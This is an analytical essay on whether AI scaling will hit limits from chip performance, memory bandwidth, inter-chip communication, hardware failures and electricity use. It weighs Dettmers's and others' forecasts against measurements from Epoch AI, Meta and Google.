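Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) is the fullest version of the argument. To compute anything, a chip has to bring data to its arithmetic circuits. Smaller transistors improve the arithmetic, but they do much less to improve the movement of data over a distance. An example is a processor's caches, the small memories that keep data close to those circuits. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because the data has further to travel. Dettmers says that designers could easily put 10 exaflops of arithmetic on one chip, about 700 times what the B300 can do, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

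Measurements support him. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance rose 62 per cent a year across all 102 chips, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose only 23 per cent. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Per dollar, 16-bit performance grew 41 per cent a year and bandwidth grew between 5 and 8 per cent.

During inference, a chip generally has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token for a user, and it does about two operations with each parameter. The H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.3 trillion bytes a second. In the time it takes to read one two-byte parameter, it could do about 600 operations. A single user's request therefore uses about a third of 1 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. To keep the chip busy, an operator would have to process around 300 requests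 together, so that the chip uses each parameter 300 times per read.

Dettmers concluded that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He said manufacturers then added features that each gave a one-time gain: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, HBM, hardware for copying data within the chip, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. He expected gains from better rack design to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thought that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained.

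### What the one-off features did

Computers traditionally stored each number in a neural network in 32 bits. Using 16 bits halves the memory each number takes up and the data the chip has to move. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that halving the number of bits usually doubles peak performance. Neural networks tolerate the rounding surprisingly well, although training often needs more precision than inference.

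Four bits can represent only 16 values, so engineers give each small block of numbers its own scaling factor to make this workable. Going from 32 bits to one takes only five halvings, and manufacturers have already made three. Dettmers is surely right that the halving can't go on for long, and Del Sozzo and colleagues also call its continuation implausible. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a claim about GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for comparing 16-bit performance on old chips with 4-bit performance on new ones. That comparison nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

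Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small grids of numbers. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in a single clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. This saves data movement as well as time, because the core uses each fetched number four times. According to Epoch AI's 2023 report, 16-bit tensor cores made chips about eight times faster on average than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The same gain would have taken about seven years at the usual rate of improvement in 32-bit performance.

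High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and connects to it through a very large number of parallel wires. When Nvidia first used HBM in its data-centre chips, their highest memory bandwidth rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second.

The dates of these features do not fit Dettmers's account. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware and HBM in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, so half of the features on his list came before the supposed peak and cannot explain the progress since then.

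Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had made a similar argument about software in 2023. He compared badly adapted programs to a nuclear plant that powers a giant flashlight shining on solar panels. Engineers can remove that kind of waste only once. He expected the methods behind AI progress to stagnate within ten years, a period that hasn't ended yet, but he also thought that AI progress was already slowing or about to slow. One commenter replied that they used to argue the same thing and had lost credibility to people who expected faster progress.

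Both arguments rely on a list of exhausted tricks, which is weak evidence about the tricks engineers haven't found yet. Moore's law also depended on a long series of improvements that each worked once. New number formats now force designers to trade memory against speed, which Dettmers gives as a reason to expect fewer such improvements in future. That reason applies much less to packaging, memory or the transistors themselves.

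### Did performance per dollar peak in 2018?

Whether chips stopped improving depends on which operations we count. The A100 replaced the V100 in 2020, and The Next Platform put street prices at about $10,000 for the A100 and $7,500 for the V100. An A100 therefore had to be a third faster to match the V100's performance per dollar. Nvidia compared the chips' peak speeds, and Lambda's *A100 vs V100 Deep Learning Benchmarks* measured how quickly they trained real models.

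| What we compare | A100 speed relative to V100 | Performance per dollar relative to V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, peak | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Training image models in mixed precision | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mixed-precision arithmetic, peak | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Training language models in mixed precision | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| A100 tensor cores in a shortened 32-bit format, against ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the V100, peak | 10 | 7.5 |

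By the strictest measure, ordinary 32-bit operations per second per dollar, value barely changed over three generations of chips. It fell from 2.1 billion for the V100 to 2.0 billion for its successor, the A100, then rose to 2.2 billion for the H100 at its 2023 price of $30,000. If Dettmers had this kind of arithmetic in mind, he was right that performance per dollar had stalled. But by then developers were training large models mainly on tensor cores, using shorter numbers.

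A fairer test uses the same number of bits for every chip and includes their tensor cores, which all of these chips have. By this measure, the A100 offered about 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as the V100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200, which went on sale in late 2024, offered about 2.7 times as much as the A100. That is a fivefold improvement in seven years, or about 26 per cent a year. The figure is rough because the prices come from different sources, but it is far too large for performance per dollar to have peaked in 2018.

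Epoch AI's own estimate is higher, at 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 36 to 66. It covers all the main AI chips and gives more weight to those buyers spent more on. To adjust for precision, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so switching to shorter numbers normally doesn't raise a chip's measured performance.

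The B300 is an exception. It does about three times as many operations in 4 bits as in 8, so its score is more than 50% higher in 4 bits. Epoch AI rates the GB300, which uses the same generation of processor, as 2.3 times better value than an H100. If that rating uses the 4-bit speed, as seems likely, the GB300 is only about 1.5 times better value in 8 bits. Some of the recent growth therefore comes from the step to 4-bit numbers, which Dettmers calls the last such step.

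Progress was also uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who checked in mid-2024 could easily have concluded that progress had stopped.

The price of computation depends on profit margins as well as chip technology. By Epoch AI's measure, Google's TPU v6e was almost six times better value than an H100, mainly because Google pays little more than the cost of manufacture, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin. Competition could lower the price of computation for some time even if nobody made a better chip.

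### What would happen if chips did stop improving?

Dettmers thinks better GPUs used to cancel out the exponential cost of scaling, so that developers paid steadily rising sums for steady improvements and only now face exponentially rising costs. But their costs were already rising exponentially, because even before 2018 they got most of their extra compute by using more chips.

If chips had stopped improving while spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, training compute would have doubled about every 6.6 months instead of every 5.2. After five years, the largest models would have had about a sixth of the compute they would otherwise have had, though compute would still have grown much faster than Moore's law. Chips are therefore less of a constraint than Dettmers suggests, and his deadline depends more on how long investors will keep paying.

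### How much of a chip goes unused

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, wrote a reply a week after Dettmers's essay. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises it. Fu accepted that the physical constraints were real but thought developers were wasting most of their hardware's capacity. Training runs for leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often used about 20 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and inference often used less than 10 per cent. Better software and training with 4-bit numbers could recover much of the rest.

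Better utilisation would add less than Fu's figures suggest. Raising it from 20 to 100 per cent would make training five times faster, which is about one year's growth in training compute, but no real job reaches 100 per cent. Epoch AI's 2023 report gives a typical range of 20 to 70 per cent for training, so a gain of two or three times is more plausible. Developers could make this gain only once, as with the step to 4-bit numbers.

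The low figure for inference partly supports Dettmers's argument, since much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused because memory can't supply data fast enough. Software can help by grouping requests, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, which limits the group's size.

Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware. Developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips, so those models could not show what the newest clusters would achieve. Epoch AI's sales figures support him. Blackwell chips made up about 20 per cent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and almost 80 per cent a year later. Buyers then needed time to install the chips, so any apparent plateau in late 2025 was poor evidence of what Blackwell could do.

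The two men debated their essays in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu said that AI agents could already write GPU kernels, the small programs that control a chip's arithmetic. He regards writing them as one of the hardest tasks in programming. If agents can do it, raising utilisation should get easier. Dettmers agreed that people should use agents, since he can think AI is useful and still argue that chips face a limit.

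### Chips in 2026

In February 2026 Nvidia announced that Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300, delivered up to 50 times as much inference per watt as the H100's generation. The figure came from SemiAnalysis benchmarks of agentic work, in which a model carries out a long series of steps (Future Timeline, 2026). The chips themselves improved much less, as the B300's peak performance per watt in 8-bit arithmetic is only about 45 per cent higher than the H100's. The rest of the gain must come from 4-bit numbers, memory, software and faster links between chips. Fifty times is also the maximum, so many users will see a smaller gain.

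In *The Reticle Limit* (2026), Geoff Anderson, who began his career measuring the masks used to print chips, made a similar correction. He reduced a marketed 30-fold improvement between generations to about 18-fold by removing what he calls a one-time accounting trick, and put the improvement in the hardware itself at 47 per cent. So Dettmers has a point about where the gains now come from, but for a company that pays by the token, a gain from the whole rack is worth as much as one from the chip.

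Google's chips were still getting faster in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of its TPUs rose about 65 per cent from the previous quarter, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 20 per cent more powerful. This increase reflects a switch to newer models. The estimates leave out price, so they don't show whether performance per dollar is still growing. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, before Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell.

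Dettmers's claim that GPUs will no longer improve "meaningfully" has no date or threshold. Rubin's price and 8-bit arithmetic speed will be a good test once enough chips have sold to show what buyers really pay. Nobody can fully score his rack design forecast, or the longer version of his scaling forecast, before the end of 2027. Developers are planning beyond that date. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

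## Did communication between chips limit the size of training runs?

A million chips can train a larger model only if they can work on it together. Several people with experience of large computer systems expected communication between chips to become the main obstacle to larger training runs. Others thought very large machines would break down too often to finish a job.

### Splitting a model across chips

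A language model is a stack of layers, each made up mostly of large grids of parameters. During training, the chips pass a batch of text up through the layers, pass corrections back down, update the parameters and start on the next batch. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes the ways to divide this work.

The simplest way to split training across chips is data parallelism. Each chip or group of chips trains a full copy of the model, and the copies combine their corrections after every batch.

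Tensor parallelism splits the grids inside each layer. Each chip computes part of the layer's output, and the chips have to combine these parts before the next layer can start. They do this several times per layer, so engineers prefer to split a layer only among chips with very fast links, such as those in the same server.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Each station passes only about ten thousand numbers per token to the next, so the chips communicate little. But later stations are idle until the first results arrive. With p stations and a batch cut into m pieces, each station is idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With 16 stations, that is 94 per cent of the time if the batch is processed as a single piece, and 19 per cent if it is cut into 64. Newer schedules can remove almost all of this idle time.

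Some models also divide their layers into "experts", which engineers can put on different chips. Each token uses only a few experts. Large training runs combine several methods, because each method creates more traffic as engineers rely on it more. Lohn and Musser give the example of Megatron-Turing, a 2021 model with 530 billion parameters. Each copy of the model took up 280 GPUs, with its layers spread over 35 servers. The eight GPUs in each server shared the work of every layer stored there. Eight copies ran at once on different data.

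### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that the part of a job that has to happen in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If that part takes a share s of the time on one processor, then N processors speed up the job by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/N). If s is 1 per cent, 1,000 processors make the job about 91 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster.

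John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem. He therefore held the running time fixed, rather than the size of the job as Amdahl had. If a machine with 1,000 processors spends 1 per cent of its time on serial work and the rest with every processor busy, a single processor would take about 990 times as long to do the same work (0.01 + 0.99 × 1,000).

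Training mostly fits Gustafson's description. Developers use larger clusters to train larger models on more data, usually within a few months, and a larger model gives them more work to divide among the chips. But some of the work has to happen in order, because each layer depends on the output of the layer below, and each batch starts from the parameters the previous batch produced.

The easiest way to use more chips is to train on fewer, larger batches. This works up to a point called the critical batch size. Each batch gives an estimate of how to improve the parameters, and once the estimate is accurate enough, more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from 2018 in which the improvement per step is proportional to 1/(1 + B/b), where b is the batch size and B is the critical size. A batch of the critical size achieves half the greatest possible improvement, and one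 ten times larger achieves 91 per cent. Raising the batch size from B to 10B would therefore use ten times as many chips for only 1.8 times as much progress per step, with returns diminishing as they do under Amdahl's law.

The critical batch size rises as models improve, because it takes more text to detect the errors that remain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. A run with 1,000 times the compute would process about 32 times as much text in batches only 3.2 times larger, so it would need ten times as many steps. By their rule of thumb, the model would also have about 2.5 times as many layers. The chain of operations that must happen in order would therefore be about 25 times longer, and the cluster would have to do each operation 25 times faster to finish in the same time. That speedup is much smaller than the 1,000-fold increase in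 compute, but operations cannot keep getting faster indefinitely.

### Predictions of a maximum cluster size

In the 2020 comment that predicted an imminent limit on chips, Dettmers also argued that developers could not get round the limit by using more chips. He reasoned that because the speed of light is fixed and "networking scales abysmally", a cluster that grew beyond some maximum size would lose processing power. He wrote that doubling the number of GPUs already sometimes doubled the training time.

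Lohn and Musser, who also thought the cost of training would soon be too high, called the traffic between processors "arguably the main impediment" to larger models. They calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year. That was only 0.2 per cent of their estimate of annual supply, so they thought coordinating the chips would be harder than finding them. They also reported that some experts doubted developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips than they were already using.

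Dettmers's argument applies to only one of the two ways a network can slow training. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before even a short message arrives. When bandwidth runs short, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Eight times as many GPUs might halve utilisation, which would still make training four times faster. Adding chips stops helping altogether only when latency becomes the limit. Training was far from that point in 2024, because network delays were typically measured in microseconds, while a GPU took 1 to 10 milliseconds to multiply two matrices. If a job slows down when it gets more GPUs, the cause is probably a poor network or a poor division of the work, and engineers can fix both.

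Clusters kept growing. Megatron-Turing's developers used 4,480 GPUs in total, and Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes a Meta cluster in Ohio with hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several buildings, which Meta plans to expand to about a million. The paper doesn't give the number of these GPUs used for a single training run.

Lohn and Musser were partly right about the number of parameters, which did stop growing so quickly. Llama 3.1 405B was smaller than Megatron-Turing. The slowdown came mainly from research published in 2022, rather than from traffic between chips. The research showed that developers had been training models on too little text for their size, so they began to spend more of their compute on data.

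### Machines that fail every few hours

Supercomputer designers also worried about reliability. From the late 2000s, researchers planning machines that could do 10¹⁸ operations a second warned that some part would always be failing. If each chip fails independently, the average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. Large jobs regularly save their state as a checkpoint and restart from the latest one after a failure. If saving and restarting take longer than the usual gap between failures, the job never finishes.

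Meta's report on Llama 3 records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training. Software handled almost all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

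The log works out to about one unexpected interruption per 51,000 hours of GPU time. Two years later, Lee and colleagues reported one per 47,000 hours while Meta was training its Muse Wonder models, a figure that has since improved to more than 54,000. Reliability per GPU seems to have changed little, although Meta may have counted interruptions differently in the two reports and the newer GPUs are more complex. At the improved rate, a job on a million GPUs would be interrupted about every three minutes.

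The share of a cluster's time that goes into useful training steps is called goodput. Muse Wonder's was above 85 per cent in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated goodput in much larger clusters, assuming that each chip fails once a year:

| What happens when a chip fails | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
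|---|---|---|---|
| The whole job stops | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| The job pauses, then continues on the remaining chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Only one of eight separate groups is affected | 98% | 88% | 80% |

The supercomputer designers' fear looks justified in the first row, but that row assumes one failure per chip per year, which is five or six times the rate Meta experienced. At Meta's rate, a million GPUs would fail about as often as 160,000 to 190,000 of the simulated chips. A job that can continue on the remaining chips might keep its goodput above 80 per cent if it recovers within tens of seconds, as the simulation assumes. Failures at this scale waste a lot of expensive hardware time, but they don't stop a job from finishing.

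### Training in several places at once

Developers have even begun to train single models at sites far apart, mostly because of limits on electricity, which suggests that the network is not their worst problem. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect the sites.

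Google was already training its first Gemini models "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites" in 2023, according to a company statement that Lockwood quotes in *multicluster training*. Nvidia later trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 GPUs, divided between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training ran at more than 96 per cent of its speed in a single data centre. Nvidia sells the equipment, and 3,000 GPUs is a small cluster by current standards, but the result makes physical sense. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Tensor parallelism would add that delay several times in every layer, while data parallelism adds it only about twice per batch, which usually takes seconds. Engineers can therefore keep the frequent exchanges within each site and send only the occasional ones between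 sites.

### Communicating less often

Ordinary data parallelism still needs a fast connection, because the copies exchange corrections after every batch. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method that makes these exchanges much rarer. Each group of chips trains its own copy for H steps, then computes the change in its parameters. DiLoCo averages these changes across groups and uses the average as one large correction to a shared model. Every group then continues from the updated model. If H is 500, the groups communicate 500 times less often.

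The copies diverge between exchanges, so each training step improves the shared model somewhat less. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025), going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing training compute by 1.5. Extending that pattern suggests that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

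The 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets the groups train without waiting for each other. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. A group that breaks down rejoins later. Douillard and colleagues found that models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well on benchmarks with this method as with ordinary training, although benchmarks might miss a small loss in quality. The failures in these tests were simulated, and the real clusters had only thousands of chips. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

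Some groups want to go further and train models over the public internet, on computers owned by many different people. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI calculates that at that speed, ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. DiLoCo and compression make much smaller models feasible. The largest finished example is Covenant-72B, which about 20 participants, each with eight GPUs, trained on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens, according to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*. That took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Clark thinks the model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned now.

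A larger model, Orion-100B, divides its layers among 16 separate GPUs, so no participant needs enough memory for the whole model. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that it trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data centre, or a little over 50 per cent including the time spent synchronising copies. The 48 GPUs were in five data centres in the United States, although the company behind Orion-100B describes it as distributed globally. The company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a model of this size needs. The run shows that the method works, but it did not produce a useful model.

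Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be less of a problem for these projects than finding enough computers. The projects' training compute has grown about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doubts they will catch up with the largest developers this decade. Governments have a reason to watch them, because many proposals for regulating AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large data centres that are easy to find.

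Developers have also started to use more compute for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips. The model makes many attempts at a problem and is trained to favour those that score best. Separate computers can generate these attempts using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so a slow network matters much less. When the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, the computers generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

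### How close are training runs to the limit?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph made the most careful estimate of where communication would become a serious problem. They simulated three-month training runs on Nvidia GPUs and searched for the best way to divide each one. They took the limit to be the size at which utilisation fell below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. For models that use all their parameters on every token, trained on H100s, the results were:

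| Assumption | Training compute at the limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Servers of eight GPUs, joined by a standard fast network | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All GPUs joined by links as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Those faster links and a tenth of the latency | 5 × 10³¹ |
| The standard network, with batch sizes growing much faster | 3 × 10³³ |

Grok 4 used about a fortieth of the lowest figure. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that figure in late 2027. Growth may well have been slower since 2025, and several changes have favoured developers. Meta's newest cluster uses racks in which 72 GPUs share the fastest links, while the simulation assumed groups of eight. Training runs are also getting longer. The limit in the underlying formula rises with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run, roughly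 the longest that Epoch AI thinks worthwhile, could be nine times larger than a three-month one.

DiLoCo would help less than its cut in traffic suggests, because it reduces the traffic between copies of a model, and a very large model also needs heavy traffic within each copy. The simulation also leaves out hardware failures, so its limits are somewhat optimistic.

Past the size at which chips become inefficient, training runs reach a maximum that adding more chips cannot raise. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer needs four multiplications in sequence, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If each multiplication takes at least 9 millionths of a second, one training step takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second. A three-month run could then have at most about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough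 for 440 trillion parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 40,000 times what Grok 4 used. Dettmers had this maximum in mind, though he expected developers to reach it much sooner.

Cost would probably limit training runs before communication between chips did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than $1 trillion at 2024 rental prices. At the same prices, even a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost more than $20 billion, far more than any known training run has cost.

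The table also shows that the limit depends heavily on the batch size. In the last row, the critical batch size grows with about the cube root of compute, as researchers at DeepSeek reported, instead of the sixth root. This change raises the limit by five orders of magnitude, more than any of the improvements to the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the faster growth rate optimistic, but they also say that the question of how the critical batch size grows has had far too little study. Experience with networks doesn't help to answer that question, because the answer depends on how models learn.

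## Were the warnings about electricity right?

Developers now train single models across several sites mainly because of limits on electricity. People were warning that computers would use too much power long before developers began doing this. The estimates in the early warnings were much too high, and those in some of the reassurances that followed were too low.

### Coal for the internet

In May 1999 *Forbes* published an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills titled "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reproduces the article and the dispute it started. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8 per cent of US electricity, and that computers and chips of all kinds used 13 per cent. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within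 a decade.

They multiplied the number of devices by the electricity each one used. They counted at least 100 million devices on the internet, so their total works out to 2,900 kilowatt-hours a year for each, or about 330 watts day and night. They assumed that a typical PC and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts. Specialists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and elsewhere replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts. Because people switch machines off or let them sleep, an office PC with its monitor and printer averaged only 60 watts over the year.

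Huber and Mills also counted the routers and servers behind each PC. Even so, the laboratory's *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999) cut their total for the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. Koomey's *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) put all office, telecoms and network equipment at about 3 per cent of US electricity, including the power used to manufacture it. Koomey added that electricity sales had grown more slowly since 1995 than in the decade before, which is evidence against an internet-driven boom in demand. Mills was hardly a neutral forecaster, since he was science adviser to an offshoot of a coal industry association.

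US data centres used 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, a quarter-century after the article. That figure leaves out home computers and chip factories, which Huber and Mills included, but nothing suggests that even with them, the total was ever near half.

### Work done and energy per unit of work

Computers' electricity use equals the amount of computing work multiplied by the energy used per unit of work. Efficiency gains lower the total only if efficiency improves faster than the work grows. Huber and Mills understood this and wrote that demand for computing was rising much faster than efficiency.

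For most of the next two decades, efficiency nearly kept up with the growth in computing. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) examined the world's data centres between 2010 and 2018. According to Axios' *Study* (2020), computing work grew by 550 per cent over that period, while energy use rose 6 per cent, to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). That is equivalent to work growing about 26 per cent a year and energy per unit of work falling about 20 per cent a year.

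This balance depended on how fast work grew. If work had grown 50 per cent a year with the same gains in efficiency, energy use would have more than quadrupled in those eight years.

Some of the gains also could not continue, because they came from companies moving their computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which keep their machines busier and use less electricity for cooling. In 2020 the average US data centre used 59 per cent more electricity than its computers did, while the big cloud companies' sites used about 10 per cent more. An operator who has cut this overhead to 10 per cent can save little more electricity by reducing it further.

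### An estimate that was 88 times too high

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) extended the worry about energy to AI in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They ran several language models for up to a day each and measured the power the processors drew. They then multiplied this by the training time that the models' developers had reported, and added 58 per cent for cooling and other overheads. They estimated that training the larger version of the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, emitted only 192 pounds of carbon dioxide.

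Strubell and colleagues' famous estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which software tries many variants of a model to find a better design. They estimated that Google's search for a model called the Evolved Transformer emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues corrected the estimate in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Most of them worked at Google and could look up the search's actual energy use. It had used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the published estimate was 88 times too high.

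Most of the error was in the amount of computation. Google had run the search on a small proxy task, which took less computation than full training, and scaled up the best designs afterwards. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every trial used the full-size model. The search took 979 million training steps, and their total of 274,120 hours is exactly what those steps would take at the speed of the larger Transformer, which needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps. This assumption made their estimate of the computation 18.7 times too high. They also assumed ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, while Google had used its own more efficient chips and buildings, which accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

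Google's paper on the search gave no energy figures and described the proxy task so subtly that outsiders could easily misread it. Other writers made the error far worse by treating the emissions from the whole search as those from training one model. Training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer emitted about 2.4 kilograms, roughly 120,000 times less than the estimate for the search. Thompson and colleagues also relied on the faulty estimate in a 2021 article to warn that their hypothetical $100 billion image classifier would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

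But training runs soon exceeded even the mistaken estimate. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, released in 2020, used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly twice what Strubell and colleagues had wrongly attributed to the search.

### Did the carbon footprint of training shrink?

A year later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that total emissions from training would plateau and then shrink within the decade if everyone in the field adopted four practices. These were choosing efficient models, using chips designed for AI, training in cloud data centres, and picking places with clean electricity.

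Patterson and colleagues found that the four practices together cut energy use 83-fold and emissions 747-fold within four years, compared with training the original Transformer to the same quality on a 2017 GPU in an average data centre. Google's GLaM outperformed GPT-3 and emitted about 14 times less carbon in training, though much of that reduction came from a cleaner electricity supply. They also noted that data centres' energy use had hardly risen by 2018, although a 2010 forecast had put the increase at 70 per cent.

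"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" also reports that machine learning made up between 10 and 15 per cent of Google's energy use in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. This is less reassuring than it looks, because Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020. If machine learning's share held steady, its energy use grew by about a quarter in that year.

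The larger problem was that these comparisons mostly held model quality fixed, and developers wanted better models. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimated the footprint of 234 notable AI models and found that training energy and emissions had grown exponentially from 2013 to 2025. It estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, used 32.8 gigawatt-hours, about 25 times as much as GPT-3, and emitted about 12,000 tonnes, or 15,000 including hardware manufacturing.

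Morand and colleagues had to use national averages for the carbon content of electricity, so they could not tell whether a developer had chosen a site with cleaner power. For one model, BLOOM, their method estimated emissions of 220 tonnes, when the published range was 50 to 80. To test whether this mattered, they simulated electricity that became 25 per cent cleaner every year from 2019, and emissions still rose.

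More efficient chips could not have offset this growth either. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, so energy per operation would have had to fall by the same factor to keep electricity use level. With both at peak speed, the H100 does only three or four times as many operations per joule as the chip that trained GPT-3.

*Counting Carbon* (2023) gives some support to the original forecast. In its sample of 95 models over nine years, emissions did not rise consistently for each task, and those from training translation models had fallen since 2019. So emissions for a task may well plateau once developers are satisfied with a model's performance on it. Total emissions kept growing because developers moved on to harder tasks.

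All the evidence on leading models up to 2025 goes against the forecast, but nobody publishes a worldwide total for training, and the decade is not over. Individual runs need not keep growing, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than Grok 3. Figures for final runs leave out experiments and failed attempts, which Morand and colleagues note can make up at least half of a model's footprint. Company-wide emissions also go against the forecast, but they are a poor test of it because they cover more than training. Google reported that its emissions in 2023, including those from its suppliers and all of its services, were 48 per cent above their 2019 level.

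### Electricity for everything else

Data centres also run trained models, which is called inference, and handle websites, email and storage. Patterson and colleagues cited estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of machine learning work. Total data-centre electricity use could therefore have risen sharply even if Patterson and colleagues had been right about training.

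The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 1 per cent of data centres' electricity. But generating video or carrying out a long series of steps can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

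Suppose a service answers a million simple queries a day, and each uses one unit of energy. Engineers then cut the energy per task tenfold, which would reduce the total from 1,000,000 units to 100,000. Meanwhile, 1 per cent of the requests become agentic tasks that each need 1,000 times as much energy as a simple query. The 990,000 simple queries now use 99,000 units, and the 10,000 agentic tasks use 1,000,000. The service uses about 10 per cent more energy than before, although it has no more users and every kind of task has become ten times more efficient.

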